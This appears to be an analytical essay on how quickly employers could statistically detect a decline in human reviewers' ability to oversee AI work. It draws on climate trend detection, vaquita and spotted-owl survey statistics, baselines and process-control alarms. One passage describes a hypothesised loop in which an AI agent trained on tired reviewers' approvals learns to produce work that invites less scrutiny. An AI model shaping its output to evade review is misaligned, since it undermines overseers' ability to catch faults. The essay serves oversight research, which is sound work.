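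The 2.0-year results are rough because they rest on only eight quarterly readings, and Li and colleagues recommend their simplified formula only for records of about 15 or more. With eight readings, the employer also has to estimate the noise from very little data, which lowers the chance of detection from 90% to about 77%. A ninth quarter of data would restore it to 90%. The main example is less affected and needs 21 quarters instead of just over 20.

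Short records cause more trouble when they are used to predict how long detection will take. An employer that estimated φ from its first eight quarters would get a plausible range of about 3 to 8 years around the answer of 5.1 years, using Weatherhead and colleagues' method for uncertainty in φ.

The assumed noise of 4 points is also a minimum, because it comes only from the number of tests. Real reviewers have busy and quiet quarters, and if their true catch rate also varied by 2 points from quarter to quarter, the wait in the main example would lengthen slightly, to 5.5 years. Extra tests can't remove this variation, so running sixteen times as many would shorten the wait to 3.4 years instead of 2.0, and the catch rate would have fallen by 7 points instead of 4 by then.

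### Faster declines are found sooner, after more has been lost

Multiplying the wait by the yearly trend gives the change at detection. With quarterly tests and no autocorrelation, it is

change at detection ≈ 3.2 × noise^(2/3) × trend^(1/3)

A faster decline takes less time to detect, but the catch rate falls further before detection. If the decline is eight times as fast, detection takes a quarter of the time, and the catch rate has by then fallen twice as far.

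If all the noise comes from the limited number of tests, the loss at detection is proportional to the cube root of the ratio of the trend to the number of tests per year. An employer that expects a decline four times as fast therefore needs four times as many tests to detect it at the same loss. To halve the loss at detection, it needs eight times as many. Dividing 400 tests a year into monthly rather than quarterly batches makes no difference, because the monthly results are noisier but there are three times as many of them.

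A slow decline can let more faults through before detection than a fast one. Suppose AI introduces 1,000 real faults a year into the work that these reviewers check. If their catch rate falls by 2 points a year, they will have missed about 260 more faults by the time of detection than they would have at the original rate. If it falls by 8 points a year, they will have missed about 160 more, because the employer finds the problem much earlier. At detection, though, the reviewers are weaker after the fast decline than after the slow one.

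Conservation biologists have faced this problem with declining species. In *The Uses of Statistical Power in Conservation Biology* (1993), Taylor and Gerrodette simulated surveys of the vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the northern Gulf of California. If 300 vaquitas remained, ten annual surveys could reliably detect a decline only if it was at least 18% a year. At that rate, 42 animals would be left when the surveys ended, a loss of 86%. They warned that if governments waited for a statistically significant decline before strengthening protection, the species would probably go extinct first.

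The surveys became less precise as the animals became rarer, because observers had fewer sightings. In the simulations, the typical error was 21% of the population when there were 1,000 vaquitas and 39% when there were 250. Tests of AI dependence could also become less precise if the most dependent people refuse to work without AI, because each round would have fewer participants. Those who remained would also be less representative.

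Taylor and Gerrodette also re-examined a study that had concluded the northern spotted owl population might be stable because it found no significant decline. Even if the owls had been declining by 4% a year, the study would have had at most a 64% chance of detecting it, and probably nearer 13%. An employer could easily make the same mistake of treating a non-significant result as a sign of stability. After two years of the quarterly tests in the main example, the catch rate has fallen by 4 points, but the chance of a significant result is little more than one in ten. A report of "no significant decline" would be accurate, but the board could learn almost nothing from it about whether the catch rate had fallen.

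### A decline that speeds up

The formula assumes a steady decline, but people could lose skills faster as more of their colleagues stop practising them, or as each new AI system takes over more of the work. Suppose the catch rate has already fallen by 0.5 points when the employer starts tracking it, and the total fall then doubles every year. For the first three years, the fall is no larger than the ordinary noise of 4 points in a single quarter's result. It reaches 8 points, twice the noise, after four years and 16 after five.

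A straight-line trend test would have only about an even chance of detecting this decline after four years, but would almost certainly detect it by the end of the fifth. A straight line drawn through the true values for the first three years and extended to year five would give a total fall of about 6 points, well under half the true fall.

Better measurement brings detection forward by less here than it does with a steady decline. Running four times as many tests halves the noise, so the fall reaches twice the noise one year earlier. Running sixteen times as many makes it two years earlier. Earlier detection is still worth having, because the loss is half as large for each year gained.

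Delays after detection do much more harm when the decline is accelerating. Suppose the employer takes six months to report the result and another year to retrain its reviewers. With a steady decline of 2 points a year, the catch rate falls 3 more points in those 18 months. In the accelerating case, the total fall grows from 8 points to almost 23. The catch rate is then about 57%, and reviewers miss more than twice as many errors as they did at the start.

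The doubling couldn't continue for three more years after the fifth, because the fall would exceed 100 points. There is also no evidence that oversight declines in this way. But the example shows why someone should decide how to respond to an alarm before it comes. An employer that can require a second reviewer the morning after an alarm will lose much less than one that must first appoint a committee.

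### How far the climate method carries over

Fitting a slope to catch rates uses the same arithmetic as fitting one to temperatures. It assumes a linear trend and normally distributed noise with constant variance.

Planted-error results can come close to meeting these conditions. With 100 tests and a catch rate near 80%, chance variation in the measured rate roughly follows a bell curve, and the noise grows only from 4 percentage points to 4.6 as the rate falls to 70%. The condition that the trend is a straight line is the hardest to defend. Formal authority often changes in steps, as when a manager switches on automatic approval, and skills might decline slowly at first and then quickly.

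Climate scientists also have only one Earth to observe. In *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations*, Mankovich, Gavrilov and Camps-Valls (2026) try to separate forced change from internal variability in a single record. Their model predicts each state of the climate from the previous state, the known history of outside influences such as greenhouse gases and volcanoes, and random noise. They fit the model to the record, then run it without the noise to estimate the forced change. They treat the difference between the record and this estimate as internal variability.

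A large company could try something similar, using the share of work done by AI as the outside influence and the catch rate as the record. But Mankovich and colleagues gave their model 100 years of earlier history so that its starting point no longer mattered, while a company might have two or three years. They could also check their method on simulated climates, where the average of many runs shows the true forced change. There is no control run and there are no simulated companies, so nobody could check the company's estimate of how AI had changed its catch rate.

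Another difference from the climate case is that weak oversight may itself increase AI use, whereas a warm month doesn't raise greenhouse gas emissions. A team whose reviewers are already struggling may adopt AI sooner. A model that treated AI use purely as a cause would then count some of the earlier weakness as an effect of AI.

AI can also change the noise. Suppose an employer measures noise of 4 points before introducing AI, but it rises to 6 because some reviewers rely on the AI heavily and others ignore it. Detecting the 2-point decline then takes 6.6 years instead of 5.1. If the employer keeps assuming 4 points, its tests will raise false alarms 19% of the time instead of 5%. Climate scientists also worry about changing variability, but they can study it in long simulations.

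People also change their behaviour when they are measured. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Suppose reviewers' ability to catch real faults falls by 2 points a year, but they gradually learn what planted errors look like, which adds 1 point a year to the measured catch rate. The measured rate then falls by only 1 point a year, and the decline takes 8.1 years to detect, by which time the true fall is 16 points. If recognising planted errors adds 2 points a year, the test shows no decline.

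The AI could adapt as well. The same paper describes a loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers then use those approvals to train the next version. Because the training rewards approval, the agent may come to produce work that invites less scrutiny. The loop is a hypothesis, but it has no counterpart in climate measurement, since observing the stratosphere by satellite doesn't change its temperature.

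Climate scientists also have a physical theory that predicts a pattern of warming in the lower atmosphere and cooling above it. *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature* reports that including satellite measurements of the middle and upper stratosphere increased the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold. The same gain would cut the wait in the planted-error example from 5.1 years to 1.7.

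Research on automation begins to describe such a pattern. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) attributes this to lost practice, because AI now does the work that kept overseers competent. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, expect people's results to improve with AI while their understanding gets worse.

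This suggests measuring both assisted and unaided work, and looking for assisted work to improve while unaided work gets worse. Heavier workloads would probably harm both, and better training would probably improve both, so seeing opposite trends would help rule out those explanations. Measuring only the gap between the two wouldn't be enough, because it also widens if the AI improves while people stay just as capable. The theory is a much weaker guide than the physics of carbon dioxide, since it doesn't predict how large either change should be or which should appear first.

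### Is noise really what delays detection?

The calculations support the view that people will be late to notice a decline in oversight. Even with 400 planted errors a year, more than most small teams could manage, a decline of 2 points a year takes about five years to detect. If Lin and colleagues are right, the results that managers see will meanwhile be improving, so nobody will feel much need to look for a decline.

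A rival view is that AI is changing work so fast that noise hardly matters. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of code changes with any human review fell by 21 percentage points in at most 28 months, or at least 9 points a year. Even with monthly noise of 2 points, five times the sampling error, the formula gives a wait of about 10 months to detect the decline. Anthropic's figure for research led by Claude rose from about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, a change large enough to see without a trend test.

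On this view, researchers lack agreed definitions and access to data, and are still proposing basic measures of AI dependence. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human–AI Systems* (Di Santi, 2026) proposed a "Dependency Ratio" and several related indices only in March 2026. When the US Census Bureau reworded its question about firms' AI use, the reported rate jumped, probably by more than actual use had grown in the previous year.

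Bollinger and colleagues, who study the broader problem of AI systems operating outside human control, find that many of the most informative traces, such as records of what a model did and internal logs of its requests, are proprietary. Outsiders see even less when organisations run AI on their own machines instead of through a cloud provider. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are easier to get, but Bollinger and colleagues rate them as only moderately useful for detection.

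Each view seems right about a different kind of measurement. Delegation is changing quickly and leaves records, so the main obstacles to tracking it are defining it and getting access to those records. Reviewers' ability to catch errors may be changing much more slowly, and few employers measure it.

If the second view is right and the obstacles are definitions and access, detection may still be late. The employer in the main example would lose 6 points during a three-year delay, whether the cause was an argument over a definition or a lack of funding. In the accelerating case, the same delay makes the fall eight times as large. Planting more errors won't help until somebody has settled what to measure and obtained permission to measure it.

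People may also learn to supervise AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. If the catch rate fell by 2 points a year for three years and then recovered, the quarterly tests would probably miss both the decline and the recovery, but missing them would do limited harm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* considers this possibility and rejects it, arguing that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. That worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it consists largely of short studies and personal accounts. A few years of repeated tests would settle the question better.

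### Measurements that would bring the date forward

The easiest way to detect a decline sooner is to start with a good baseline. Suppose the employer plants 1,600 errors before it introduces the AI, to measure the starting catch rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and then plants 100 a quarter. If the decline begins when the AI arrives, the wait before detection falls from 5.1 years to about 3.6, by which time the catch rate has dropped 7 points instead of 10. This works only if the later errors are as hard to find as the earlier ones.

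With a baseline like this, managers can also use a simple rule. *Assured autonomy* (2025) recommends statistical process control, a method factories use to notice when a machine has drifted out of adjustment. It combines continuous measurement with preset alarms and rules for responding to them. For example, the employer could raise an alarm whenever a quarterly result is more than 12 points (three times the noise) below the baseline. If the baseline is accurate and the catch rate falls by 2 points a year, the chance that an alarm has gone off passes 50% after four years and 90% after five and a quarter. If nothing changes, the chance of a false alarm at any of the quarterly checks over the same five and a quarter years is about 3%.

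A hospital could apply such rules to the monitoring that *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes, in which senior clinicians hold weekly or monthly reviews of overrides, near misses and the time taken to process AI output, with extra reviews after incidents and software updates. Interpreting the override rate would still require a separate check on the AI's accuracy, but a sudden change in the rate could prompt that check.

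Indicators with less noise would help too, just as surface warming emerges earliest where temperatures vary least, such as in the tropics. For oversight, one such indicator might be the catch rate for easy errors. If reviewers catch 98% of them, 100 tests have noise of only 1.4 points. The noise grows as the rate falls, but a decline of 2 points a year would still be detectable after about three and a half years. A decline of 1 point a year would be detectable about as soon as the 2-point decline in the main example.

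Easy errors would mostly test attention. A reviewer who approves work without reading it will miss even obvious errors, but one who has lost expertise may still catch them for years. The employer therefore needs to include some hard errors too, even though they add noise.

Combining several indicators reduces the noise further, provided they don't all fluctuate together. Suppose an employer has four, each with the same signal-to-noise ratio as the planted-error test. If their noise is independent, averaging them cuts the wait from 5.1 years to 3.2. If the noise in every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the wait is 4.3 years. The employer should choose the combination in advance, because testing four independent indicators separately at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm about 19% of the time when nothing had changed.

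Organisations could also shorten the wait by sharing results. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that networks of monitoring sites could detect trends sooner, depending on how closely the sites' readings are correlated. If 25 teams each ran the quarterly test and their noise were independent, the average would reveal the 2-point decline in about 1.7 years. But teams that use the same AI may all have a bad quarter when it changes. If the correlation between teams' noise were 0.2, the wait would be 3.1 years, and adding more teams would not bring it below about 3.0. A network would therefore work better if it included teams that use different AI systems and some that use none.

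A level shift increases the time needed to detect a decline, from 5.1 years to 8.1. Testing reviewers on both the old and the new AI for a few months would also avoid much of that increase.

Whether this is worth paying for depends on the cost of missed faults. Cooke (2015) estimates the monetary value of a proposed satellite mission whose more accurate instruments could confirm a climate trend from a shorter record. *Monetizing the Value of Science Missions* explains that if a better system detects warming ten years earlier, and governments then cut emissions, its value is the damage avoided from those ten years of emissions. The investment makes sense if that value exceeds the system's extra cost.

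For the employer with 1,000 real faults a year, running sixteen times as many tests would reveal the decline about three years sooner. If the employer then restored the original catch rate immediately, it would avoid about 220 missed faults by running about 10,900 extra tests, or about 50 tests for each missed fault avoided. That would not be worthwhile for spelling mistakes, but it probably would be well worthwhile for security flaws in a payment system. With 10,000 faults a year, the employer would need only five extra tests for each missed fault avoided. If nobody acted on the result, the extra tests would not prevent any missed faults.
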